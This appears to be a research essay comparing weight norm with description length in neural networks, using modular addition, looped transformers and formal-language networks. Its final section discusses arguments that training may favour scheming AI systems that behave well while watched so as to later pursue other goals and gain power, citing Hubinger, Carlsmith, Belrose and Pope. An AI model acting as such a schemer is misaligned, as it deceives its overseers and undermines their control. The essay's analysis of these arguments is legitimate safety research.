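They also trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up generalizing only partially, including one with 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. The lookup calculation's figure of 1,680 pairs is in the same range, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the transformer has a different activation, an embedding and only a few frequencies.

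These experiments are good evidence that, once there is enough data, a network that adds has a smaller norm than one that memorizes. Adding also takes a shorter program than memorizing, so the two measures agree here. But the experiments do not compare the Fourier circuit with other networks that generalize equally well.

### The usual program as a network

The table compares the four-neuron ReLU network, which adds the inputs and then subtracts p if necessary, with other ReLU networks. We use the L2 norm because it matches the degree of ReLU. For each network, the table gives the norm needed for a margin of 1 at p = 59, with each neuron's input and output weights scaled to minimize this norm.

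| ReLU network | L2 norm at margin 1 |
|---|---|
| All frequencies | 25 |
| Lookup, 3,481 neurons | 194 |
| One frequency | 330 |
| Add and subtract p, 4 neurons | 3,400 |

These figures are also calculated. The two Fourier rows assume cosine weights and enough neurons for the unwanted waves to cancel. None of the four networks is known to have the smallest norm possible for its kind. But the four-neuron network's norm would have to fall more than a hundredfold to match the Fourier circuit's, and the gap widens quickly as p grows, because the squared norm grows like p⁴ for the four-neuron network and like p for the Fourier network with all frequencies.

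The wrap-around increases the network's weight norm. With p = 59, when the sum rises from 58 to 59, the answer drops from 58 to 0. To produce this drop in one step, the network multiplies the difference between two ReLU neurons by p. A cosine returns smoothly to its starting value without a jump. In ordinary code, comparing the sum with p takes a few characters, however large the drop.

The usual program also needs few logic gates in digital hardware. For p = 59, each input fits in six binary digits, and a standard circuit uses about 80 gates to add the inputs digit by digit, subtract 59 and select one of the two results. The number of gates grows in proportion to log p, whereas a one-hot network needs p weights in every list.

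One-hot inputs also contain no information about the order of the numbers. Suppose we shuffle the names of the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers, each independently at random. Any network for addition can solve the shuffled task if we reorder its weights to match, and this leaves its norm and margin unchanged. But the shortest program now has to contain the three shuffles, which takes nearly 800 bits at p = 59. Weight norm therefore does not depend on whether the numbers are in their usual order, although this accounts for most of the difference between one line of code and a much longer program.

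### Making the wrap-around cheap

A sine activation removes the need for a jump. To see how two neurons are enough, let the first have the input weights 2πa/p and 2πb/p. Its output is the sine of 2π(a + b)/p. The second has the same weights plus π/4 in every entry, which adds a quarter turn to the sum, so its output is the cosine. With sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p) as output weights, the logit of c is

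cos(2π(a + b − c)/p)

The input lists are straight lines, as in the four-neuron network. This is almost a direct translation of the usual program, with the activation replacing the remainder operation.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* also proves that, with a bias, the same two neurons can add any number of inputs. At a fixed width, any sine network that fits its training data generalizes once that data contains roughly p examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The researchers trained wider sine and ReLU networks on sums of up to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough data, the sine networks' accuracy remained almost perfect, while the ReLU networks' accuracy fell to chance.

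Even with a sine activation, the network with the fewest neurons doesn't have the largest margin. The sine of a number never exceeds 1, so enlarging the input weights does not enlarge the logits, and the paper measures the size of a sine network by its output weights alone, taking the largest sum of absolute output weights for any one answer. By this measure, the two-neuron network has a normalized margin of about 0.004 at p = 59, while a network with two neurons for each of the 29 frequencies has a margin of at least 0.72. The paper's guarantee for wide networks requires a margin that does not shrink as p grows, which the two-neuron network does not have.

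The input format can also make the circle easier to represent, because a network whose inputs are already angles doesn't have to use weights to arrange p unrelated symbols in a ring. In *Teaching Transformers Modular Arithmetic at Scale*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) used an angular embedding, more varied training data and a new loss function to go beyond earlier models, which had added at most six numbers with moduli up to 1,000.

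### Compressing trained networks

The networks compared so far were constructed rather than trained. Compressing a trained network's weights gives an upper bound on their description length, because the compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the weights. But most of the file is taken up by random digits left over from initialization and training.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) therefore simplified the weights before compressing them. They replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, rounded the entries and searched for the settings that gave the smallest file without changing the training loss by more than a fixed amount. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

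They applied this to transformers trained on four operations modulo 113, including addition. In regularized networks, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the networks generalized. Without regularization, it stayed high and the networks never generalized. But seeing the rise and fall depends on good compression. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the pattern was no longer clear for addition in networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

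DeMoss and colleagues also explain why a small norm does not guarantee a short description. The number of bits a weight can hold depends on its range divided by its precision. Weight decay reduces the range, but a small weight can still carry information in its later digits. During training, they added noise to the weights to limit their precision and penalized the number of independent directions in each matrix. Networks trained this way compressed better than those trained with weight decay alone.

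Even after compression, the networks are still much longer than the one-line program. A short description limits how much worse a network can do on unseen data than on its training data. When the training data is 20% of the addition table, this limit on the error rate is informative only if the description is shorter than about 5,100 bits, even for a network with no training error. The one-line program is well under that length, but none of the trained networks compressed that far.

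### Counting linear pieces

In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) proposed the linear mapping number, which estimates how many linear functions a network needs to handle its inputs. It is based on the function the network computes instead of its weights. They moved in a straight line from one input to another and checked whether the output also moved in a straight line. If it did, one linear function could serve both inputs. They calculated the number by repeating this test for many pairs and grouping inputs that could share a function.

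For addition modulo 31, this number fell between memorization and generalization and then levelled off. During the fall it was almost proportional to the test loss, while the L2 norm had a more complicated relation to it. The measure has clear advantages in simple cases. For example, a deep network without nonlinear activations always computes a single linear function, so its number is 1 whatever its norm. But only the first hidden layer showed the gradual fall. A network is also close to linear before training, so a low value is a sign of a good solution only if the network also fits the data.

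*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) attributes grokking on subtraction modulo 97 to Occam's razor, citing Kolmogorov complexity and description length. Part of its evidence is that the network's activity concentrates in a few frequencies as it generalizes. This concentration shortens a list of the frequencies in use, but it can't be a general sign of small norm, because the max-margin quadratic network uses every frequency.

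### The learning coefficient

Another way to measure description length is to ask how precisely we have to specify the weights. Choose weights at random near a solution, and let V(ε) be the probability that their loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and apart from logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ≈ constant · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Specifying weights that meet a loss tolerance of ε takes about λ · log₂(1/ε) bits, so halving ε adds about λ bits. If every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights. λ is smaller if many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged.

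*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) estimated λ using a random walk of the weights around the end point of training. λ grew almost exactly in proportion to p in networks that had learned addition, and roughly like p² in networks that had memorized a random table. In the memorizing networks, λ nearly matched the number of stored answers up to p = 25, apart from a constant offset. This was a hackathon project with small moduli, and the estimates for addition were about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit.

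Both results fit what we would expect from one-hot inputs. A memorizing network has to store about p² answers. A Fourier circuit has to place p symbols on a circle, and one-hot inputs contain no information about their order. In both cases, λ grows much faster with p than the length of the one-line program, which only has to include the roughly log₂ p binary digits of p.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also found that λ barely depended on how many frequencies a network used. For the largest prime they tested, networks used four to seven frequencies, but the estimates of λ stayed within about 10% of one another. An encoding that lists neurons would get longer with each additional frequency, and most additional frequencies would also increase the margin.

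*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for λ in quadratic networks with squared error and K hidden neurons. For a memorizing network whose input weights stay near their random starting values, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a typical generalizing network, λ is K(3p − 1)/2.

Cullen and colleagues argue that grokking is a move from a solution with a high λ to one with a low λ. But the formulas give the opposite order for their main experiment, where p = 53 and K = 1,024 and λ is at most about 27,000 for memorization and about 81,000 for generalization. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the memorization formula treats the input weights as fixed and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that λ would be lower if the network effectively used fewer neurons.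 The generalization formula would give about 12,000 for the max-margin network with the fewest neurons, which has 156.

The measurements support the argument better than the formulas do. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated λ rose to a peak while the networks memorized the training pairs, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved. It kept falling for a while after the networks had generalized, even though the average curvature of the loss began to rise again.

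The final λ also grew in proportion to the width of the network, although networks of every width learned to add. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only a slight increase in larger networks. The two projects used different set-ups, so each result may be right for its own. But the table of answers is the same at every width, so a measure that grows with width must reflect the network's weights rather than the length of the shortest program for addition.

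## When do small weights and short programs coincide in general?

Weight norm and size rank the correct networks for modular addition differently. But for some other kinds of network, researchers have proved that the smallest norm corresponds to the shortest description. The descriptions are computer programs in one proof, logic circuits in another and logical formulas in a third. None of these proofs covers the one-hidden-layer network for modular addition, and the conditions it fails to meet explain much of why the two rankings differ.

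### Programs and looped transformers

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves the result about programs for looped transformers, which run their input through the same block of layers repeatedly. After each pass the network gains one more position of working memory, so neither its running time nor its memory has a fixed limit.

Every weight must be a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, such as 0.01, and no weight may exceed a fixed maximum. For a function f, let N be the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by δ², among all such networks that compute f. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, then

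N ≈ K / log₂ K

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K goes to infinity. The same holds for the sum of the absolute weights divided by δ. For a K of one million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

With fixed precision, the norm limits the number of non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight has a size of at least δ, so it adds at least 1 to N, and the network has at most N of them. A weight's value holds only a few bits, but its position, meaning which two neurons it connects, can hold many more. If weights could be any real number, a single one could store a whole program in its digits while adding almost nothing to the norm.

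One half of the proof shows that a network with a small norm has a short description. Musat first deletes every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, since it has no effect. With S non-zero weights, at most about S neurons remain. A program can list the non-zero weights of each remaining neuron in order. Naming the neuron at the other end of a weight takes log₂ S bits, so the whole list takes about S · log₂ S bits, plus a number of bits proportional to N for the values and the bookkeeping. A simulator of fixed length then runs the network from the list. Because S is at most N, K is at most about N · log₂ N, so N can't be much smaller than K / log₂ K.

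The other half turns a program of n bits into a network. Musat stores the program in a b × b block of weights. Exactly k of these weights equal δ and the rest are zero, and the program determines which ones equal δ. With b ≈ n/(log₂ n)² and k ≈ n/log₂(b²/n), there are at least 2ⁿ possible arrangements, enough for every program of that length. For very large n, k is close to n/log₂ n.

The network reads this block one entry per pass. Some neurons mark the current row and others the current column j. For each row i, a ReLU neuron computes

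ReLU(W_ij + δ · r_i − δ)

where r_i is 1 for the current row and 0 for the others. The neuron for the current row outputs the stored entry W_ij, and all the others output zero. The markers then move on. This reader needs about 11b further non-zero weights, which become negligible next to k as n grows.

The program ends up in the network's working memory, where a fixed set of weights runs it by simulating a universal machine. Each memory position holds one symbol, attention fetches the symbols in neighbouring positions, and a ReLU layer carries out the machine's next step. The norm of these fixed weights doesn't depend on the program. This half of the proof needs the loop, because unpacking the program takes b² passes and running it can take arbitrarily many more.

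The network this construction produces is an interpreter containing a compressed program. Musat's theorem concerns only the smallest possible norm, so it doesn't show that training would ever find such a network. Musat's 2025 work on grokking does address the path the weights take during training.

### How complex a function has to be

The theorem does not determine the norm for any particular function. Only finitely many functions have a Kolmogorov complexity below a given bound, and finitely many exceptions cannot change a limit. For example, the smallest N for addition modulo 113 could be a thousand times K / log₂ K without contradicting the theorem.

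The construction also approaches its limit slowly. For a program of a million bits, Musat's formulas give a block with about 375,000 non-zero entries, which is 7.5 times n/log₂ n. The factor falls to 2 only at about 10^13 bits. Below about 190,000 bits, the formulas no longer guarantee enough arrangements to store every program. Other choices of b would work for shorter programs, but a complete program for addition modulo 113 takes only a few hundred bits in an ordinary programming language. At that size, the universal machine would need far more non-zero entries than the stored program.

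We can make modular addition more complex by choosing a larger prime p. Specifying a typical prime takes about log₂ p bits, so the program would reach 190,000 bits with a prime of about 57,000 decimal digits. A looped transformer could still add modulo such a prime because it reads its inputs digit by digit, but a network with one-hot inputs would need p weights in every list.

The two architectures also scale very differently with p. For typical large p, Musat's theorem puts N near log₂ p / log₂ log₂ p, while the quadratic network with one hidden layer needs a cubed L2,3 norm of about 3.7 · p^1.5 to reach a margin of 1.

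### Many small weights or a few large ones

Musat's way of describing a network also works for a single hidden layer, once we round the weights. The table shows the number of non-zero weights in three quadratic networks for p = 59. We calculated these numbers from the constructions described earlier, assuming six neurons per frequency in the Fourier networks and one neuron per pair in the lookup network.

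| Network | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|
| One frequency | 1,062 |
| Lookup | 10,443 |
| All frequencies | 30,798 |

This order is the reverse of the order by L2,3 norm. A lookup neuron has one non-zero weight in each of its three lists, whereas a wave fills all 59 entries of each list. But at a margin of 1, the weights of the network with all frequencies are typically about 0.16, compared with 0.79 for the non-zero weights of the lookup network. With real-valued weights, a network can reduce its norm by spreading the same computation over more, smaller weights. In Musat's setting, it can no longer do this once the weights have shrunk to δ.

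Fixed precision alone would not reverse the order by norm. With δ = 0.001, rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of δ would hardly change the norms. The norm is close to a count of the non-zero weights only if most of them have size δ, the smallest possible. Musat's networks can have such small weights because they only need to give the right symbol the highest score, by any margin, whereas the comparison for modular addition requires a fixed margin.

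### The smallest norm and the typical network

Adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss is equivalent to looking for the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior, which makes small weights more probable than large ones. Solomonoff's universal prior explicitly favours functions with short programs, giving each function a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program. Musat looked for a connection between the Gaussian prior and short programs in looped transformers and obtained a partial result against it.

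Suppose we draw all the weights of larger and larger looped transformers independently from a common distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it approaches a finite number μ, almost none of the networks ever produces output. To produce output, a network needs at least one coordinate of its internal state with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the output. With d weights in total, the probability that such a coordinate exists is at most about μ²/d. For an expected 100 non-zero weights among a million, this bound is about 1%.

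Giving each function a probability that falls exponentially with its N would not help, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so there are roughly N^N functions whose smallest norm corresponds to N, and N^N grows faster than any exponential.

Musat leaves open whether a prior with a growing number of non-zero weights could still favour simple functions in some other way. The result does not apply to a one-hidden-layer network of fixed width, which always gives some answer. For looped transformers, the result means the link between norm and program length holds for the smallest network but may not hold for a typical one.

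### Circuits and residual networks

A short program can take a very long time to run, but a network without a loop performs only a fixed number of steps. For such networks, logic circuit size is a more natural measure than program length, because a circuit has a separate gate for every operation. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates circuit size to a norm of residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. The circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates and approximate a real-valued function to within ε.

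The norm differs from the one that weight decay reduces. In its simplest form it is

R = Σ_i |θ_i| · (how strongly the output responds to a change in θ_i)

so a weight counts for more if the output depends on it more. To see why a small R implies a small circuit, suppose we delete weights at random and enlarge the survivors so that the output stays the same on average. If the chance of keeping a weight is proportional to its term in R, an error of ε requires only about R²/ε² surviving weights, however large the original network was. This argument ignores some higher-order effects, so Jacot's proof uses a stricter version of R.

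In the other direction, a network can imitate a circuit. It computes AND as a minimum, OR as a maximum and NOT as a change of sign, each with a few ReLU neurons. If circuits of size ε^(−ω) are enough for an error of ε, with ω > 1, then networks with an R of roughly ε^(1−ω) are enough too, provided the function is sufficiently continuous. Pruning such a network gives a circuit of size

R²/ε² ≈ ε^(2−2ω)/ε² = ε^(−2ω)

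which is the square of the original size. Minimizing R therefore guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest one, apart from constants and small corrections to the exponents. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows about a million.

The gap is much smaller for functions composed of smooth steps, and Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only when the intermediate steps are highly irregular. It is still an open question whether gradient descent minimizes R.

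Modular addition doesn't meet several of the conditions. The network has one hidden layer, while Jacot allows any depth, and the theorem about its margin uses a different norm. Jacot's bounds also describe how fast circuits must grow as ε shrinks, but a circuit of fixed size can compute a finite table exactly.

Even if the guarantee applied without any constants, it would not rule out memorization. With one-hot inputs and p = 59, a circuit must read at least 116 of the 118 input wires to distinguish all the inputs, and combining 116 wires takes at least 115 two-input gates. The square of 115 is 13,225, but a lookup circuit with one AND gate per pair, and OR gates to collect the pairs for each answer, has only 6,903 gates. The same comparison holds for every prime p ≥ 5.

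### Formulas and two-layer networks

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier et al., 2025) studies a network much closer to the one for modular addition. It has one hidden layer, inputs that are true or false, and weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. These networks correspond one-to-one to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), such as "(x and not y) or (y and z)". Each hidden neuron can represent one bracket, where a weight of 1 includes a variable, −1 includes its negation and 0 leaves it out. The output neuron joins the brackets with "or".

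Mingard's doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), which develops this work, reports that the length of the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weight norm of a network that computes it. Weight decay therefore penalizes formula length, and it improved generalization considerably. Random networks of this kind are also exponentially more likely to compute functions with shorter formulas, so here the prior and norm minimization both favour short formulas.

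There is some evidence that gradient descent has a similar preference. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) found that gradient descent converged to compact networks whose neurons matched the terms of the formula, although many other networks fitted the training data perfectly.

The correspondence between small weights and short programs doesn't require a loop or a limit of large complexity. But modular addition has no short formula. With p = 7, the answer is 2 if (a = 0 and b = 2) or (a = 1 and b = 1), and so on through seven pairs. Each pair needs its own bracket because a bracket restricts a and b separately. A bracket that was true for both (0, 2) and (1, 1) would also be true for (0, 1), whose sum is 1.

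The full table therefore needs p² brackets, one for each pair, and no table needs more. In a network of this kind, the solution with the smallest norm is the lookup network. Norm and description length coincide, but by this measure addition is as complex as a table of random answers can be. (Parity, which is addition modulo 2, is a well-known case of a function without a short formula, and the thesis discusses why these networks generalize badly on it.)

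Real-valued weights and a quadratic activation change this result. A hidden neuron no longer has to represent a bracket, and waves reach the required margin with a smaller norm than stored pairs do.

### A counter with large weights

In experiments on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, penalizing the weight norm and minimizing description length clearly favor different networks. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) uses strings of n a's followed by n b's. To predict when a string will end, a network has to count.

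They built a recurrent network by hand that adds 1 to its memory for every a and subtracts 1 for every b. It was correct for all n up to 1,500, the largest n tested. They then trained networks of the same architecture with 3,360 combinations of settings, including L1 penalties (the sum of the absolute values of the weights) and L2 penalties. The best of these networks was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

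To compare the two networks, the researchers calculated several losses in a small region around each. The description-length loss adds the prediction error to the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions. The table gives the lowest value of each loss in each region, with a coefficient of 1 for both norm penalties.

| Loss | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
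|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty | 2,480 | 163 |
| With L2 penalty | 372,000 | 420 |
| With description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Both networks predict the training strings equally well, but the L2 penalty of the hand-built one is almost 900 times as large. Its gates, which control what enters and leaves the memory, have to be almost fully open or closed to keep the count from slowly drifting. This requires large weights, as does subtracting p in one step in the four-neuron network for modular addition.

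The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of exact counting. Lan and colleagues chose 127 as the basic weight of their construction partly because it has a short encoding, and they did not try to minimize the norm, so another network that counts equally well might have a much smaller one. They also examined only small regions of the loss surface, and acknowledge that better solutions may exist outside them.

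### Starting from an exact solution

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They kept strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and added strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, balanced parentheses (Dyck-1), balanced parentheses and brackets (Dyck-2), nested sums, and a tiny fragment of English. For each language, they had a recurrent network that predicts every next symbol with the correct probability.

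They placed this exact network in a population of networks and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the networks with lower loss. In one experiment the changes could add or remove neurons and connections, and in another they could only alter the weights. If an objective is suitable, the search should keep the exact network or replace it with one that is at least as good.

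The table shows the networks that the search selected for Dyck-1. "Excess" is the percentage by which the error on test strings exceeds the theoretical optimum.

| Objective | Bits, free architecture | Squared norm | Excess | Bits, weights only | Squared norm | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network at the start | 113 | 15.0 | 0.0% | 113 | 15.0 | 0.0% |
| Description length | 113 | 10.0 | 0.1% | 113 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
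| L1 penalty | 753 | 31.5 | 7.5% | 259 | 8.3 | 1.1% |
| L2 penalty | 1,140 | 24.7 | 10.7% | 408 | 5.3 | 1.2% |
| No penalty | 353 | 189.1 | 15.1% | 355 | 125.0 | 1.3% |

(Without a penalty, the researchers capped the description at about three times that of the exact network, so the last row does not show how long it would otherwise have become.)

With a free architecture, the L2 penalty led to a network with ten times the original description length. This network also has a larger norm than the exact one, so the result does not show that a smaller norm favours a longer description. The larger network was selected because it fitted the accidental patterns of the training strings better, which lowered their description by 65 bits while the squared norm rose by about 10. The penalty was too weak to prevent this overfitting.

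The search over weights alone is better evidence that small weights and short descriptions conflict. In that search, the L2 penalty reduced the squared norm from 15.0 to 5.3, but the description grew from 113 to 408 bits and the test error rose slightly.

The other languages gave similar results. With a free architecture, the description-length objective came closest to the optimal test error on all six. But for Dyck-2 and the fragment of English, it did not keep the exact networks and chose much shorter ones whose error was 2% above the optimum. The researchers report one random seed for each experiment, so small differences between objectives may not be reliable.

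Abudy and colleagues then trained exact networks by gradient descent. For Dyck-1, the encoding of the weights grew from 148 bits to about 4,900 with an L2 penalty, about 5,100 with an L1 penalty and about 4,900 with no penalty, so most of the increase must come from gradient descent adding digits to the weights. The penalties did make the predictions worse: excess error rose from 0.8% to 4.4% with L2 and 5.0% with L1, but only to 1.0% without a penalty. The researchers could not train with the description-length objective in this way because it has no usable gradient.

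### What a small weight should cost

These experiments do not contradict Musat's theorem, because their weights have no fixed precision. In the encoding that both teams use, 0.1 takes few bits because it equals 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 takes more because it equals 1117/50,000. Yet the L2 penalty on 0.02234 is only about a twentieth of the penalty on 0.1. A network can therefore store details of its training data in many small, precise weights while adding little to the L2 penalty.

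Musat also proved that a penalty on the squared norm can produce nearly the shortest total description of network and data, again in the limit of large complexity. The penalty's coefficient has to be about (log₂ C)/δ², where C is the length in bits of the shortest total description and δ is the smallest magnitude a non-zero weight can have. Every non-zero weight then adds at least log₂ C bits to the penalty. For Dyck-1, the exact network and the training strings together take about 1,660 bits, so the smallest non-zero weight would add about 10.7 bits. An L2 penalty with a coefficient of 1 adds only 0.01 for a weight of 0.1.

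For modular addition, a penalty on description length would probably not select the max-margin network. At p = 59, the four-neuron ReLU network that adds its inputs and subtracts p has 640 non-zero weights, all whole numbers. Even the quadratic network with a single frequency has 1,062, nearly all of them fractions.

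## What follows for arguments that training favours AI systems with simple goals?

Some AI safety researchers use the idea that training favours simple solutions to predict what goals future AI systems will have. They worry especially about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can later gain power and pursue other goals. A schemer and a system with the intended goals can behave identically in training, just as a Fourier circuit and a lookup network can give identical answers. A bias towards simplicity might then determine which one emerges, since the training data cannot.

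### The length of the code for a goal

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares three kinds of system that perform perfectly in training. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has a goal that refers to the intended one, such as doing what its developers want. The third, called a schemer, has an unrelated long-term goal and does what the developers want only as a means to it.

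Hubinger assumes that all three need the same knowledge of the world and the same procedure for making plans, so that only the goal makes a difference:

complexity = world model + planning procedure + goal

An AI system with the intended goal built in needs all of it specified. A system that only refers to the goal needs less specification, but the reference has to be right. For example, a duckling that identifies its mother as the first thing it sees will follow a human if a human raises it. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal, perhaps collecting gold coins, and can work out from its world model what the developers want. Its advantage therefore grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

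Simplicity here means program length, the amount of code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement. Hubinger treats speed separately. A schemer whose goal is gold coins has to work out that it should behave well, so a preference for fast computation would count against it. He expects this to help little, because in one translation experiment the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalized worst. He also leaves open how large the schemer's advantage is, and says it matters a great deal whether it is 10 bits or 10,000.

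This version of the argument assumes that training reaches the same simple solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger's evidence for this includes grokking on an arithmetic task. The experiments on modular addition only partly support the assumption, because networks that grok usually give the same correct answers but use different frequencies from run to run. Hubinger argues separately that, if the route does matter, gradient descent needs to make only a small change to turn an early, imperfect goal into a long-term one.

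### The number of parameters

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the argument in more detail and is more doubtful about it. Program length depends on the programming language, and Carlsmith does not know whether the differences between languages are small enough to ignore here. He mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters (weights) a network needs to encode an algorithm. He also warns against using "simple" to mean "probable", because the claim that training favours simple results would then be true by definition.

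Training could favour algorithms that use few parameters, because the remaining parameters can then improve performance elsewhere. Many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, so training could produce whichever of them needs the fewest parameters, while a non-schemer needs a more specific goal.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't save that many, because it also has to understand honesty to pass as honest. It can save only on the extra parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves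 at most about 50 parameters.

How much 50 bits matter depends on how training favours simplicity. If each extra bit halves the probability that training selects a goal, a goal that takes 50 more bits is about 10^15 times less likely to be selected. If simple goals help only by leaving parameters free, freeing 50 out of a trillion makes almost no difference. Carlsmith does not assume that each extra bit halves the probability, and most of the disagreement about the size of the effect is about which assumption is right.

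Carlsmith has three other doubts about the argument. The strategic reasoning a schemer needs may itself take parameters. Taken at face value, the argument implies goals that have nothing to do with training, such as maximizing hydrogen if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. And if training keeps simplifying goals, a would-be schemer cannot protect its present goal by cooperating with training, which removes much of its reason to do so. Carlsmith concludes that schemers' goals are probably simpler than the alternatives, but that the differences "may be quite small". He gives more weight to a looser argument based on the number of ways a system could end up scheming.

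### Is "simple" just another word for "likely"?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both arguments. They point out that the argument from numbers would also imply that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible inputs learned to add four-digit numbers and generalized to new ones, although almost every function that fits those 992 examples is wrong on most of the other inputs.

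They object mainly that "simplicity" is ambiguous in the simplicity argument. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then calling schemers simple only repeats the claim that they are likely. If it means whatever neural networks tend to learn, the question is empirical, and they think the evidence counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that it is no longer being watched. Scheming also requires chains of reasoning, which they expect to be hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

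They also doubt that a trained system has a separate goal that one could swap without changing the rest. On their view, a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so the network may contain no goal whose length we could measure.

Finally, they parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits can behave very simply on unseen inputs, such as by always giving the same output, while one that generalizes has to do something complicated. By the argument's logic, training should therefore favour overfitting.

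Modular addition can be used to test the parody's premise. A lookup network for the training pairs behaves very simply on all other pairs, since it gives every answer the same score. But its norm grows with the number of training pairs and eventually exceeds that of the max-margin network for the full table. Simple behaviour on unseen inputs does not make the whole network simple, because storing the training answers also adds to the norm. In Hubinger's argument, the schemer needs no similar addition, since it derives its good behaviour from a world model that every candidate needs. Carlsmith's extra parameters for strategic reasoning might be such an addition.

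### Replies and restatements

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of the argument replied that nobody should count functions equally. They said that simple functions correspond to more settings of the network's weights, so counting those settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. They saw counting and simplicity as the same argument, because a short specification leaves many bits free to take any value. A sceptic asked what counting adds once simplicity determines how much each function counts. The sceptic also cited a video-game agent that had learned to run to the right edge of the screen, where the coin always was, instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this.

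*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this dependence on the measure. A random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. The post argues that "a random goal" is just as underspecified. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling. The post's author replied that genomes that produce legs would also be rare among all possible genomes for animals as intelligent as a mouse, but evolution produces legs easily.

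Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) restate the argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* and give simplicity a smaller role. They expect training to strengthen a motivation to the extent that the resulting behaviour gets the motivation selected. They treat simplicity, measured by the parameters used to represent a motivation, as one of several prior tendencies. It might favour schemers over a patchwork of special-purpose habits, because one general motivation works in every situation. But it might equally favour systems that simply seek reward, or seek to be selected for use. They therefore use other considerations to compare these systems with schemers, namely that there are more possible schemers but reward-seekers need less reasoning.

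Mallen and Shlegeris also note that earlier discussions usually measured the complexity of the goal alone, rather than of all the weights involved in pursuing it. The difference matters because a goal that is short to state may take many weights to pursue.

### Measuring simplicity in trained networks

One can answer the objection that "simple" only means "likely" by measuring the likelihood. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in a region around a trained network where behaviour is nearly the same. A lower probability corresponds to a longer description. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000.

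If the initial weights have a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², the description length of such a region is, apart from a constant,

(average squared norm)/(2σ²) − log(volume of the region)

Description length therefore depends on both the norm of the weights and how precisely they must be specified. Small weights that must be very precise still need a long description, as in the experiments on formal languages.

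Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with one deliberately trained to do badly on unseen images. By the end of training, the second classifier occupied a smaller region, so its description was longer, but for much of training it had occupied the larger one. They do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They hope the method will eventually help detect scheming, but they have not tested whether it does.

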